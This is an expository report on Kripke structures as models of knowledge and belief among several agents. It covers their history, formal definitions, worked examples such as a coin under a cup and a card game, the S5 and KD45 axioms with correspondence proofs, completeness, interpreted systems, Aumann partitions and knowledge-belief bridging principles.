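# Kripke structures as models of knowledge and belief among several agents

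## What a Kripke structure is and how it defines knowledge

A Kripke structure is a mathematical model of what a group of agents know or believe about the world and one another. It consists of a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be, and a relation for each agent that links each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. An agent knows a fact when it holds in all the worlds that agent considers possible. Kripke structures are named after the logician Saul Kripke, who published their general form in 1963. They are the usual semantics (the account of what makes a formula true or false) for epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief.

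Philosophers first developed epistemic logic, mostly for a single knower, and economists and computer scientists later applied it to several. In a car sale, an example from *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the seller has to consider what the buyer knows about the car's value, and the buyer has to consider what the seller knows about the buyer's knowledge. The agents in the book can also be robots or wires in a computer system. Researchers have more recently used epistemic logic in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. If the goal is about what somebody knows, the program has to store the agents' knowledge, usually in a Kripke structure. Burigana and Fabiano (2026) define a planner's states this way in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, the official guideline for the epistemic track of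 a 2026 planning competition.

### Why truth tables are not enough

In ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and" and "or", the truth value of a compound sentence depends only on the truth values of its parts. For example, if p is true, then "not p" is false.

A truth table can't define "Anne knows that p", because the truth value of p doesn't settle whether Anne knows it. Suppose a coin lies heads up under a cup, and let p be "the coin shows heads". Anne knows p if she has lifted the cup and doesn't if she hasn't, so the row for true p would need two different entries. The row for false p is no problem for knowledge, because nobody can know a falsehood, but "Anne believes that p" can be true or false in both rows. "Necessarily" can't be defined by a truth table either, since some truths are necessary and others aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Origins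 of Modal Logic* groups it with "it is known that" and "it ought to be that" as modalities, or modes of truth. This similarity is why a semantics that Kripke designed for necessity could also be used for knowledge.

The truth table leaves out Anne's information. The guiding idea of epistemic logic is that information rules out possibilities. A textbook chapter, *Epistemic Logic*, illustrates this with a crime that has three suspects: a gardener, a butler and a cook. When a credible witness reports that the gardener was out of town, the investigators rule him out. They now know that he is innocent, since he is innocent in every possibility that remains. They still don't know who did it, because it could be the butler or the cook. On this view, an agent knows p when p is true in every possibility still open to them.

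### What Hintikka and Kripke each contributed

The formal study of knowledge in modern logic goes back to G. H. von Wright's 1951 work. The account of knowledge in terms of possibilities comes from Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) calls the foundational text of the field. Jago (2006) explains Hintikka's idea with the weather. If I don't know whether it is raining, my situation could, for all I know, be rainy or dry. Seeing rain through the window rules out the dry possibility.

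Hintikka's formal apparatus in 1962 did not yet look like the modern one. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* sets it out, the basic object was a "model set", a set of sentences that obeys certain rules. It never contains both a sentence and its negation, for instance, and if it contains "A and B" it contains A and it contains B. A model set works as a partial description of a world. Hintikka then let some model sets be alternatives to others *with respect to an agent*, and added two rules for knowledge:

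- If "a knows that p" belongs to a set, the same sentence belongs to every alternative to that set with respect to a.
- If "a knows that p" belongs to a set, so does p.

Together, these rules mean that whatever a knows is true in all of a's alternatives. This is already half of the modern definition. Importantly, the alternatives depend on the agent.

According to Goldblatt's history *Mathematical Modal Logic*, Kripke's 1959 paper defined necessity using a set of assignments of truth values, one of which was marked as the actual world. A formula was necessary when it was true under every assignment in the set. For propositional logic, this amounts to a truth table with some of the rows left out. One could model a single uncertain agent this way by removing the rows that the agent's information excludes.

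The 1959 models fail with several agents because all the worlds in a model are possible relative to one another, so Anne cannot exclude a world that Bob leaves open. Each world is also just an assignment of truth values, so two worlds can't agree on all the basic facts and differ in what somebody knows. Kripke's *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I* (1963) dropped both restrictions. Worlds became members of an arbitrary set, and a separate function fixed which basic facts hold at each. Kripke also added a relation R between worlds, where H₁ R H₂ means that H₂ is possible relative to H₁, and counted a formula as necessary at a world when it is true at every world possible relative to that one. Replacing the single relation with one for each agent gives the definition of knowledge in use today.

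Kripke acknowledged in a 1959 abstract that Hintikka had independently done similar work earlier. In his history, Goldblatt also finds pieces of the idea in several other places, including Rudolf Carnap's work of the 1940s and notes that C. A. Meredith made in 1956.

### The definition

The simplest formulas in the formal language are basic facts, such as "the coin shows heads", written p, q and so on. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") and, for each agent i, K_i φ ("agent i knows that φ"). The parallel operator for belief is B_i, and B_i φ means "agent i believes that φ". The formula φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") abbreviates ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ).

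Two combinations are very common. The formula ¬K_i ¬φ means that agent i considers φ possible, that is, i does not know φ to be false. The formula K_i φ ∨ K_i ¬φ means that i knows *whether* φ is true. This is weaker than it may look, because someone can assert it of i without knowing whether φ is true.

A Kripke structure for n agents is a tuple M = (W, R_1, ..., R_n, V), where

- W is a non-empty set, whose members are the possible worlds;
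- R_i, for each agent i, is the accessibility relation of that agent, a set of pairs of worlds. The notation w R_i v means that in w, agent i considers v possible;
- V is the valuation, which fixes for each basic fact p the set V(p) of worlds where p holds.

Some authors instead define the valuation as a map from each world to the facts true there, which is equivalent. An epistemic state is a pair (M, w), where M is a Kripke structure and w is the world marked as the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the term only for structures whose relations meet some further conditions. Burigana and Fabiano impose no such conditions, and this report follows their wider usage because it is more convenient.

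Truth is always truth at a world. The notation M, w ⊨ φ means that φ is true at world w of structure M, and four clauses settle it for every formula:

- M, w ⊨ p if and only if w is in V(p).
- M, w ⊨ ¬φ if and only if φ is not true at w.
- M, w ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if φ and ψ are both true at w.
- M, w ⊨ K_i φ if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v such that w R_i v.

The clause for B_i φ has the same form as the one for K_i φ. A structure with one relation per agent can model either knowledge or belief, depending on the conditions the relations satisfy. A structure that models both at once needs two relations per agent.

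The last clause stipulates the meaning of the symbol K_i, and showing that it captures what people mean by "know" takes a further argument. Fagin and colleagues don't think there is one right model of knowledge, and they defend the clause partly with examples in which it gives the expected answers.

### A coin under a cup

In the coin example, the coin shows heads, and there are two agents, Anne (a) and Bob (b). The only basic fact is p, "the coin shows heads". Two worlds are enough: h, where the coin shows heads, and t, where it shows tails. So W = {h, t}, V(p) = {h}, and the actual world is h.

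At the start, neither Anne nor Bob has looked at the coin under the cup. Then Anne openly lifts the cup and looks, while Bob watches her but cannot see the coin. Only Anne's relation changes, while the worlds, the valuation and Bob's relation stay the same.

| | Anne's relation | Bob's relation |
|---|---|---|
| Before Anne looks | h→h, h→t, t→h, t→t | h→h, h→t, t→h, t→t |
| After Anne looks | h→h, t→t | h→h, h→t, t→h, t→t |

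By the clause for K, the formula K_a p, "Anne knows it is heads", is true at h if p is true at every world accessible to Anne from h. After she looks, the only such world is h itself, and h is in V(p), so K_a p is true at h. Before she looked, t was also accessible to her from h, and p is false at t, so K_a p was false at h.

The next formula is ¬K_b p, "Bob does not know it is heads". By the clause for negation, it is true at h exactly if K_b p is false there. Bob has access to both h and t from h, so K_b p is true at h only if p holds at both. Since p fails at t, K_b p is false at h and ¬K_b p is true.

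"Bob knows that Anne knows whether the coin shows heads" is written K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p). Bob has access to h and t, so the formula in brackets has to be true at both. At h, K_a p is true, as shown above. At t, Anne has access only to t, where the coin shows tails, so K_a ¬p is true. Bob therefore knows that Anne knows whether the coin shows heads. He doesn't know which answer she has, since K_a p is false at t and K_b K_a p is therefore false, as we would expect if he had just watched her look under a cup. Before Anne looked, the formula in brackets was false at both worlds, so K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p) was false too.

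If Anne had looked in secret, with Bob still taking her to be ignorant, two worlds would no longer be enough.

### Worlds that somebody has ruled out

After looking, Anne has excluded t, and t is not the actual world. The structure still has to keep t, because Bob considers it possible and because Anne's knowledge of Bob's ignorance depends on it. If t were deleted, h would be the only world left and Bob's relation would link h only to itself. Bob would then know that the coin shows heads without having looked.

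A Kripke structure sometimes has to include a world that every agent has ruled out. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with a card game. There are three cards, A, B and C. Players 1 and 2 get one each, and the third stays face down. In the world (A, B), player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B, and there are six such worlds. In (A, B), player 1 considers (A, B) and (A, C) possible, and player 2 considers (A, B) and (C, B) possible. Neither considers (B, C) possible, because each holds a card that contradicts it.

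In the real game, player 1 knows that player 2 does not know that player 1 holds A, and this also holds in the structure at (A, B). Player 1 considers two worlds possible there, (A, B) and (A, C). In (A, B), player 2 can't exclude (C, B), so she doesn't know that player 1 holds A. In (A, C), player 2 holds C and can't exclude (B, C), so again she doesn't know. If (B, C) were removed, player 2 would consider only (A, C) possible in that world and would know player 1's card, which would make the claim false at (A, B). So (B, C) matters in (A, B) only because player 1 considers it possible that player 2 considers it possible.

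Merging two worlds because their facts agree is just as wrong. In another of Fagin and colleagues' examples there are three worlds, s, t and u, and it is sunny in San Francisco in s and u but not in t. Agent 1 can't tell s from t, and agent 2 can't tell s from u. In u agent 1 knows that it is sunny, but in s agent 1 doesn't, so in s agent 2 doesn't know whether agent 1 knows. If one deleted u as a copy of s, agent 2 would know in s that agent 1 doesn't know it is sunny. Kripke's 1959 models identify each world with an assignment, so they can't contain both s and u.

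### Nesting and modal depth

M can represent beliefs about beliefs with just one relation for Anne and one for Bob, because each relation covers all the worlds, including those that are not actual. R_b specifies what Bob considers possible at h and what he would consider possible if the coin showed tails. To find what Anne thinks Bob considers possible, we go to the worlds Anne considers possible and look up Bob's relation there. Each further level adds a step along somebody's relation. After Anne looks, K_a K_b K_a p ("Anne knows that Bob knows that she knows it is heads") is false at h, because the path from h to h by Anne's relation, then to t by Bob's, then to t by Anne's, ends at a world where the coin shows tails.

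Without the relations, one would have to write down separately what each agent thinks, what each agent thinks each agent thinks, and so on. With two agents there are 2ᵏ chains of k names, and k has no upper limit. The coin structure represents all of this with two worlds and six arrows.

Burigana and Fabiano illustrate this with a planning example. Four blocks stand in three columns, and one block, b₁, is hidden under another. One camera, above the blocks, sees only the tops. A second camera also sees the left column, and a third also sees the right column. In the actual world b₁ is on the left, so the left camera sees everything and has access only to the actual world. Its relation also has arrows among the two worlds where b₁ is in the middle or on the right, because in those worlds the left camera could not tell where b₁ is. These arrows are needed to represent how the other two agents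 reason about what the left camera knows, since neither has ruled out both worlds.

The modal depth of a formula is the deepest nesting of K or B operators in it. A basic fact has depth 0. Negation leaves the depth unchanged, a conjunction takes the larger depth of its two parts, and putting K_i or B_i in front adds 1. So K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p has depth 1, even though K_a occurs in it twice, and K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p) has depth 2. Fagin and colleagues give an example of depth 4 from the Watergate affair, in which Dean doesn't know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows that McCord was the burglar. This is hard to follow in English, but the clauses handle it like any other formula. Each operator moves the evaluation one step along a relation, so a formula of depth k depends only on worlds within k steps of the starting point.

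A description of who knows which facts can also leave formulas of greater depth undecided. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek, in *Structures for Epistemic Logic*, consider the scenario "p is true, and neither a nor b knows it" and draw several structures that fit. One is the two-world coin structure from before Anne looks. Another has one heads world and two tails worlds. From the heads world Anne has access to one of the tails worlds and Bob to the other, and each tails world is otherwise accessible only from itself. At the heads world the two structures agree on every formula of depth 0 or 1 but differ at depth 2. In the three-world structure Anne considers it possible that Bob knows the coin shows tails, because at the tails world she has access to, Bob has access to nothing else, whereas in the two-world structure she knows that he doesn't know.

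### What a "world" is here

The formal definition only requires W, the set of possible worlds, to be non-empty. Its members can be letters, as with h and t, or numbers, or the entries in a planner's memory. In a poker game, Fagin and colleagues point out, they are the ways the cards could have fallen, and their book uses "state" and "world" interchangeably. Philosophers later asked whether possible worlds exist. *Modal Logic and Philosophy* distinguishes the period in which logicians such as Hintikka and Kripke gave modal logic its formal semantics from the following one, in which philosophers, impressed by the result, began to take possible worlds seriously as a tool of analysis.

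The word "accessibility" goes back to the idea of travelling between worlds. According to Goldblatt, the philosopher Peter Geach suggested around 1960 that one think of reaching one world from another, perhaps only in thought, perhaps in a science fiction vehicle that jumps between dimensions. In epistemic logic, w R_i v means only that agent i's information in w does not exclude v.

A world is complete only relative to the language used to describe it. In a 1969 passage reproduced in *Notes to Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig, Symons and Wang 2023), Hintikka limited the worlds to those "which we can distinguish in the part of language we use". In the Stanford Encyclopedia's running example, Zoe can hear the yard but not see it, and the only basic facts are whether there is a hen in it and whether there is a dog. That gives four worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so Zoe knows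 whether there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. None of the four worlds specifies the hen's colour. If Zoe came to wonder about it, the modeller would have to add a new basic fact and build a larger structure.

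## How properties of the accessibility relation become laws of knowledge and belief

The definition of a Kripke structure puts no conditions on the accessibility relations, so it allows an agent to "know" falsehoods. If Anne's relation leads from h only to t, then K_a ¬p, "Anne knows that the coin does not show heads", is true at h, where the coin does show heads. A credible notion of knowledge requires restricting the relations. Several familiar claims about knowledge and belief each correspond to one simple restriction.

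### Five axioms

The formula φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") abbreviates ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ). The table lists the five most important axioms, each with its condition on R_i. φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and replacing K_i with B_i gives the corresponding claims about belief. The one-character names are historical and mostly have no meaning.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on R_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K_i(φ → ψ) → (K_i φ → K_i ψ) | An agent who knows that φ implies ψ, and knows φ, knows ψ | None |
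| T | K_i φ → φ | Whatever an agent knows is true | Reflexive: w R_i w for every w |
| D | K_i φ → ¬K_i ¬φ | No agent knows both φ and its negation | Serial: for every w there is a v with w R_i v |
| 4 | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | An agent who knows φ knows that they know it | Transitive: if w R_i v and v R_i u, then w R_i u |
| 5 | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | An agent who does not know φ knows that they do not | Euclidean: if w R_i v and w R_i u, then v R_i u |

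Axiom K holds in every Kripke structure. Suppose K_i(φ → ψ) and K_i φ are both true at w. Then φ → ψ and φ are true at every world accessible to i from w, so ψ is true at all of them, and K_i ψ is true at w. This proof doesn't depend on any property of the accessibility relation. Similarly, if φ is true at every world of a structure, so is K_i φ, a rule logicians call generalization. The rule applies only to formulas that are true everywhere, and it doesn't give φ → K_i φ, which would make agents know every truth. As Fagin and colleagues point out, anyone who adopts the possible-worlds approach has to accept both K and generalization, however they choose the relations. The agents in these models therefore know all the logical consequences of what they know.

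### Proving the match

The other four axioms, T, D, 4 and 5, depend on the accessibility relation. The exact correspondence is stated in terms of frames. A frame (W, R_1, ..., R_n) is a Kripke structure without its valuation, so it specifies the worlds and relations but not which facts hold at each world. A formula is valid in a frame if it is true at every world under every valuation. T is valid in a frame if and only if every agent's relation is reflexive. In the same way, D corresponds to seriality, 4 to transitivity and 5 to the Euclidean property.

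The axiom T, K_i φ → φ, is valid in a frame exactly when R_i is reflexive. Suppose R_i is reflexive and K_i φ is true at w. Then φ is true at every world accessible from w, including w itself. Conversely, suppose R_i is not reflexive, so that some world w is not accessible from itself. Let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from w. Then K_i p is true at w but p is false there, so T is not valid in the frame.

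Axiom 4, K_i φ → K_i K_i φ, is valid when R_i is transitive. Suppose K_i φ is true at w, and take any v accessible from w and any u accessible from v. By transitivity, u is accessible from w, so φ is true at u. Since u was arbitrary, K_i φ is true at v, and since v was arbitrary, K_i K_i φ is true at w.

Now suppose R_i is not transitive. Then there are worlds with w R_i v and v R_i u but no arrow from w to u. As in the proof for T, let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from w. Then K_i p is true at w. But p is false at u, so K_i p is false at v, and K_i K_i p is false at w. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek take this proof from Johan van Benthem, whose doctoral thesis developed correspondence theory, the general study of such matches between properties of relations and laws. A concrete countermodel has worlds 1, 2 and 3, with an arrow from each world to itself, one from 1 to 2 and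 one from 2 to 3. If p is true only at 1 and 2, the agent knows p at 1 but not at 2, so at 1 they don't know that they know it.

Axiom D rules out K_i φ and K_i ¬φ both being true at a world. It holds at w if some world v is accessible from w, since φ would otherwise have to be both true and false at v. If no world is accessible from w, every formula K_i φ is true at w, because there is no accessible world where φ could be false. The agent then "knows" both p and ¬p, so D fails at w.

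For 5, suppose R_i is Euclidean and K_i φ is false at w. Then φ is false at some u accessible from w. Every v accessible from w has an arrow to u, so K_i φ is false at every such v, and K_i ¬K_i φ is true at w. If R_i is not Euclidean, there are worlds with w R_i v and w R_i u but no arrow from v to u. Let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from v. The agent does not know p at w, because p is false at u. But the agent does know p at v, so at w they do not know that they don't know p.

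Fagin and colleagues describe an everyday case of a relation that is not symmetric and violates 5. Harriet is visiting a friend and told her husband Fred so, but he has forgotten. He thinks she may be at her brother's. If she had told him that, he would remember, because she and her brother had a fight the week before. Let w be the actual world and v the one where she is at her brother's. At w Fred considers both worlds possible, but at v he considers only v possible, so w R v holds and v R w does not. He therefore knows at v that Harriet is at her brother's, but does not know it at w. Since he considers v possible at w, he doesn't know at w that he doesn't know it. T and 4 still hold, because his relation is reflexive and transitive.

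### Why the match needs frames

A single structure can satisfy an axiom although its relation lacks the matching property. Fagin and colleagues give an example with one agent and two worlds, s and t. Arrows run from s to t and from t to itself, and p, the only basic fact, is true at both worlds. The relation is not reflexive, because s has no arrow to itself. But s and t satisfy the same formulas, because the same basic facts hold at both and the agent has access to exactly t from either. If K_i φ is true at either world, then φ is true at t and therefore also at s, so every instance of T is true throughout the structure.

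This depends on the valuation. If p is false at s instead, K_i p is true at s but p is not, so T is not valid in the frame. The formulas true in one structure therefore don't establish that its relation is reflexive. This is fairly harmless, though, because any structure satisfying the axioms T, 4 and 5 can be converted, as Fagin and colleagues note, into one whose relations have the matching properties, with the same worlds and the same formulas true at each. In the example, adding arrows from s to itself and from t to s is enough.

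### T and 5 together give S5

A relation that is both reflexive and Euclidean is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive.

- Symmetric: suppose w R_i v. By reflexivity, w R_i w. The Euclidean condition, applied to the arrows from w to v and from w to w, gives v R_i w.
- Transitive: suppose w R_i v and v R_i u. By symmetry, v R_i w. The Euclidean condition, applied to the arrows from v to w and from v to u, gives w R_i u.

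The logic S5 consists of everything that follows from K, T and 5 by ordinary propositional reasoning and generalization. T and 5 force the relation to be transitive, so 4 follows from them, but many authors list it anyway for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "philosophical transparency". Symmetry corresponds to the axiom B, φ → K_i ¬K_i ¬φ, which means that if φ is true, the agent knows that they consider φ possible. B also follows from T and 5. The weaker logic S4 keeps K, T and 4 but drops 5, and its relations are reflexive and transitive, like Fred's.

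An equivalence relation divides the worlds into classes. From each world, an agent has access to exactly the worlds in the same class. All the relations in the coin and card structures are equivalence relations. After Anne looks at the coin, her classes are {h} and {t}, while Bob has the single class {h, t}.

### KD45 and false belief

Equivalence relations can't represent a false belief, because each world is accessible from itself. Suppose the coin shows heads and Anne has seen it, but Bob has misread her expression and is sure the coin shows tails. The worlds and the valuation are the same as before, with p true only at h, the actual world.

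| | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Anne's relation | h→h, t→t |
| Bob's relation | h→t, t→t |

From h, Bob has access only to t, where p is false, so B_b ¬p is true at h. Bob falsely believes that the coin does not show heads, which is a counterexample to T for belief. The structure also gives the right beliefs about beliefs. From h, Anne has access only to h, so she correctly believes that Bob believes the coin shows tails. Bob has access only to t, from which Anne has access only to t, so he believes that Anne also believes it shows tails.

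Bob's relation is still serial, since each world has an arrow to t. It is transitive, since every two-step path ends at t, which is also one step away. It is Euclidean, since any two worlds accessible from the same world are both t, and t has an arrow to itself. D, 4 and 5 therefore hold for Bob. He has no contradictory beliefs, he believes that he believes it is tails, and he believes that he doesn't believe it is heads. The logic with K, D, 4 and 5, called KD45, is the usual logic of belief, just as S5 is the usual logic of knowledge.

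In KD45, an agent can have false beliefs but can't believe that any of their beliefs is false. In any Euclidean relation, if w R_i v, then using this arrow twice in the Euclidean condition gives v R_i v. The agent's beliefs are therefore true in every world they consider possible, so B_i(B_i φ → φ) is valid even though B_i φ → φ is not. For example, Bob is certain that if he believes the coin shows tails, it does.

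Fagin and colleagues show that S5 and KD45 have simpler models when there is only one agent. For S5, it is enough to consider structures in which every world is accessible from every other, as in Kripke's 1959 models of necessity. For KD45, it is enough to consider one actual world and a non-empty set of worlds that the agent considers possible, which need not contain the actual one. These simplifications fail with several agents, and the model then needs an accessibility relation for each agent.

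### Soundness and completeness

Nothing so far rules out a further law of knowledge that is true in every structure with equivalence relations but doesn't follow from K, T and 5. To rule this out, logicians compare provability with validity. A formula is provable in an axiom system if it is the last line of a list in which every line is an instance of an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Here the axioms include all the tautologies of propositional logic, and the rules are generalization and modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ). A formula is valid in a class of structures if it is true at every world of every structure in the class.

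An axiom system is sound for a class if every provable formula is valid in it, and complete if every valid formula is provable. Fagin and colleagues prove both for each of these pairs, with any number of agents:

| Axioms | Relations in the structures |
|---|---|
| K | Any |
| K, T | Reflexive |
| K, T, 4 (S4) | Reflexive and transitive |
| K, T, 4, 5 (S5) | Equivalence relations |
| K, D, 4, 5 (KD45) | Serial, transitive and Euclidean |

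Soundness is easier to prove than completeness, since one only checks that the axioms are valid and that the rules preserve validity. To prove completeness, call a formula consistent if its negation is not provable. It is then enough to show that every consistent formula is true at some world of some structure in the class. If φ were valid but not provable, ¬φ would be consistent and so true at some world, which contradicts the validity of φ.

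The proof then builds a single structure, called the canonical structure, out of formulas. Its worlds are the maximal consistent sets, which contain no contradiction and contain either φ or ¬φ for every formula φ. Any consistent formula belongs to at least one such set, which can be built by starting with that formula, going through a list of all the formulas of the language, and adding each one that keeps the set consistent. A basic fact is true at a world if the world contains it. There is an arrow for agent i from w to v if v contains every φ for which w contains K_i φ.

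The central step is to prove that a formula is true at a world exactly when the world contains it. The proof is by induction on formula length, and the only hard case is K_i ψ. If w contains K_i ψ, then by definition every accessible world contains ψ, so by induction ψ is true there. If w does not contain K_i ψ, we need an accessible world where ψ is false. Let S consist of ¬ψ and every φ for which w contains K_i φ. If S were inconsistent, finitely many of the φs would provably imply ψ. By generalization and axiom K, the corresponding formulas K_i φ would imply K_i ψ, so w would contain K_i ψ, a contradiction. S is therefore consistent and extends to a maximal consistent set v, which is accessible from w and contains ¬ψ.

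It remains to show that the canonical structure belongs to the right class. Each axiom gives R_i a corresponding property. With T, every world w that contains K_i φ also contains φ, so R_i is reflexive. With 4, suppose w R_i v and v R_i u, and w contains K_i φ. Then w also contains K_i K_i φ, so v contains K_i φ and u contains φ. This holds for every φ, so w R_i u, and R_i is transitive. The arguments for D and 5 are similar.

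In each logic for several agents, the axioms deal with one agent at a time. By completeness, every law connecting Anne's knowledge with Bob's follows from the separate axioms for Anne and for Bob.

### Where the relations come from

Soundness and completeness results establish which relations correspond to which laws, but not which relations an agent actually has. In a plain Kripke structure, the modeller chooses the relations directly. In the interpreted systems of Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, the modeller derives them from a description of the agents, and Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek therefore call this a "grounded" semantics.

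*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) defines interpreted systems in terms of agents' states. At each moment, every agent is in a local state, which encodes the information available to that agent, and an environment state records everything else that is relevant. A global state is a tuple (s_e, s_1, ..., s_n) of the environment state and the agents' local states. A run is a function from times to global states, which describes one way the whole system could develop. A system is a set of runs, and a point is a run together with a time. An interpreted system is a system together with a valuation, which fixes which basic facts hold in each global state.

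In an interpreted system, two points are indistinguishable to agent i if i has the same local state at both. The points serve as possible worlds, and indistinguishability serves as i's accessibility relation. Because this relation is defined by equality of local states, it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so every interpreted system satisfies S5. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* describes this construction as a map from systems of global states to frames whose accessibility relations are always equivalence relations.

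Suppose a wire from a door sensor carries 1 or 0, and its local state is that value. If the wire carries 1 only when the door is open, then it "knows" that the door is open whenever it carries 1, because the door is open at every point with that local state. If the modeller adds a run in which the sensor sticks at 1 while the door is closed, the wire no longer has this knowledge at any point, even in runs where the sensor works. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on both its local state and which runs the modeller has included.

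In the three-card game, each player's local state is the card that player holds. Player 1 cannot distinguish the worlds (A, B) and (A, C) because player 1 holds A in both. The structure drawn by hand earlier follows from the rules of the game.

Some interpreted systems obey laws beyond S5. If the global states are all the combinations of the agents' local states, with no environment, then whenever agent i considers it possible that agent j knows φ, agent j knows that i considers φ possible. This holds because i's local state from one global state and j's from another always occur together in some global state. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek report this result from work by Lomuscio and Ryan.

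The card game is not such a system, because two players can't hold the same card, and the law fails in it. Let φ be "player 2 holds C". In (A, B), player 1 considers (A, C) possible, where player 2 knows φ. But player 2 considers (C, B) possible, where player 1 holds C and so knows that φ is false. No such extra law holds for interpreted systems in general, and S5 is again sound and complete for them.

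### Aumann's partitions

Economists model knowledge without formulas. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann gave each agent a partition of the set of states, that is, a division of it into non-overlapping cells that together cover everything. In a given state, the agent considers possible exactly the states in the same cell. Write P_i(w) for the cell of agent i's partition that contains w. An event is a set of states, for example all the states in which it is raining. Agent i knows an event E at w if P_i(w) ⊆ E, meaning that E holds throughout the cell. The event "i knows E" is therefore

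K_i(E) = {w : P_i(w) ⊆ E}.

In the card game, player 1's cells are {(A, B), (A, C)}, {(B, A), (B, C)} and {(C, A), (C, B)}. Let E be the event that player 2 does not hold A, which contains (A, B), (A, C), (B, C) and (C, B). Only the first cell is a subset of E, so K_1(E) = {(A, B), (A, C)}. Player 1 therefore knows that player 2 does not hold A exactly when player 1 holds A.

Partitions and equivalence relations correspond one to one. If w R_i v holds when w and v are in the same cell of a partition, then R_i is an equivalence relation. Conversely, the classes of an equivalence relation are the cells of a partition. The two definitions of knowledge also agree, because φ is true at every world accessible from w exactly when the cell containing w lies inside the set of worlds where φ is true. Aumann's structures have no basic facts and hence no valuation, so strictly they are frames. A modeller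 who names some of the events as basic facts gets a Kripke structure.

The S5 axioms are easy to see in the partition form. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) lists them as inclusions between events, so that T, for example, becomes K_i(E) ⊆ E. This inclusion holds because K_i(E) is the union of the cells that lie inside E. The agent knows any union of cells whenever it holds, so K_i(K_i(E)) = K_i(E), which gives 4. The states outside K_i(E) also form a union of cells, so the agent knows when the actual state is one of them, which gives 5.

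### What the grounding does and does not justify

The local-state definition justifies S5 well for machines. Axioms 4 and 5 don't require any process of introspection, because what an agent knows depends only on its local state and is therefore the same wherever that state is the same. If a wire carrying 1 knows that the door is open, it knows this at every point where it carries 1, so it also knows that it knows.

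Grounding the accessibility relations in local states doesn't narrow down the S5 structures. One can present any Kripke structure with equivalence relations in this way, by letting each agent's local state at a world be the agent's equivalence class containing that world, and the environment state be the world itself. An interpreted system adds an interpretation of the accessibility relations, which the logic doesn't supply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, accepting S5 commits one to equivalence relations but leaves open whether they stand for indistinguishability.

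What a person knows in the model depends heavily on what goes into their local state. The rule of thumb in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) is to include the local information that the agent may use when deciding what to do. For a finite-state machine, the state of the machine is a natural choice. For a person there is no such obvious choice, so the modeller has to decide whether to count half-forgotten facts, or things the person saw without noticing. Whatever the modeller decides, the model can't represent false belief, because every point is indistinguishable from itself. Modelling Bob's mistake about the coin requires a relation that his local state alone doesn't determine.

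In the actual world, Fred doesn't remember where Harriet said she was going. In the world where she is at her brother's, he does. If his memories are part of his local state, that state differs between the two worlds, so an interpreted system has no arrow from one to the other. In the system, Fred therefore counts as knowing that Harriet is not at her brother's, even though he thinks she may well be there. Fagin and colleagues remark that he might realize with some introspection that she can't be there, but that people don't always introspect in this way. The local-state definition describes well what follows from Fred's information, but it gives no reason to think that he has worked it out. Philosophers dispute on other grounds whether his knowledge in the ordinary sense obeys axioms 4 and 5.

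## Knowledge and belief in one structure, and the dispute over introspection

The standard objection to axiom 5 is that people are sometimes wrong about what they know. Someone who is certain of a falsehood usually thinks they know it, so they are unaware that they don't. Stating this objection precisely requires a structure that represents both an agent's knowledge and their beliefs.

### Two relations per agent

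A structure for both knowledge and belief has two accessibility relations for each agent. R_K relates each world to the worlds compatible with what the agent knows there, and R_B relates it to the worlds compatible with what the agent believes there. The clauses for K and B are unchanged, except that K uses R_K and B uses R_B. The disputes over introspection already arise for a single agent, so agent subscripts are unnecessary here.

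The definition does not connect the two relations, so an agent could know p and believe ¬p at the same world. Logicians connect the relations with bridging principles, three of which matter most.

| Principle | Formula | In words | Condition on the relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Kφ → Bφ | An agent believes whatever they know | If w R_B v, then w R_K v |
| Transparency | Bφ → KBφ | An agent who believes φ knows that they believe it | If w R_K v and v R_B u, then w R_B u |
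| Certainty | Bφ → BKφ | An agent who believes φ believes that they know it | If w R_B v and v R_K u, then w R_B u |

The condition for entailment is that every R_B arrow is also an R_K arrow. If it holds, the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs are among those compatible with their knowledge, so anything true throughout the larger set is true throughout the smaller one. If it fails, some world v is accessible from some world w by R_B but not by R_K. Let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from w by R_K. Then Kp is true at w and Bp is false. The proofs for transparency and certainty have the same form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hintikka introduced entailment and transparency in 1962 but endorsed only entailment, and certainty comes from Wolfgang Lenzen's 1978 work.

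In the example where Bob misreads Anne's expression, the coin shows heads (world h), he is certain that it shows tails (world t), and his R_B has the arrows h→t and t→t. Suppose that R_K has all four arrows, since Bob has not seen the coin. Then his knowledge obeys S5, his belief obeys KD45, and entailment and transparency both hold. Certainty fails, however. R_K leads from t to h, so at t Bob does not know that the coin shows tails. Since t is the only world compatible with his beliefs, he is certain that the coin shows tails and also certain that he doesn't know it.

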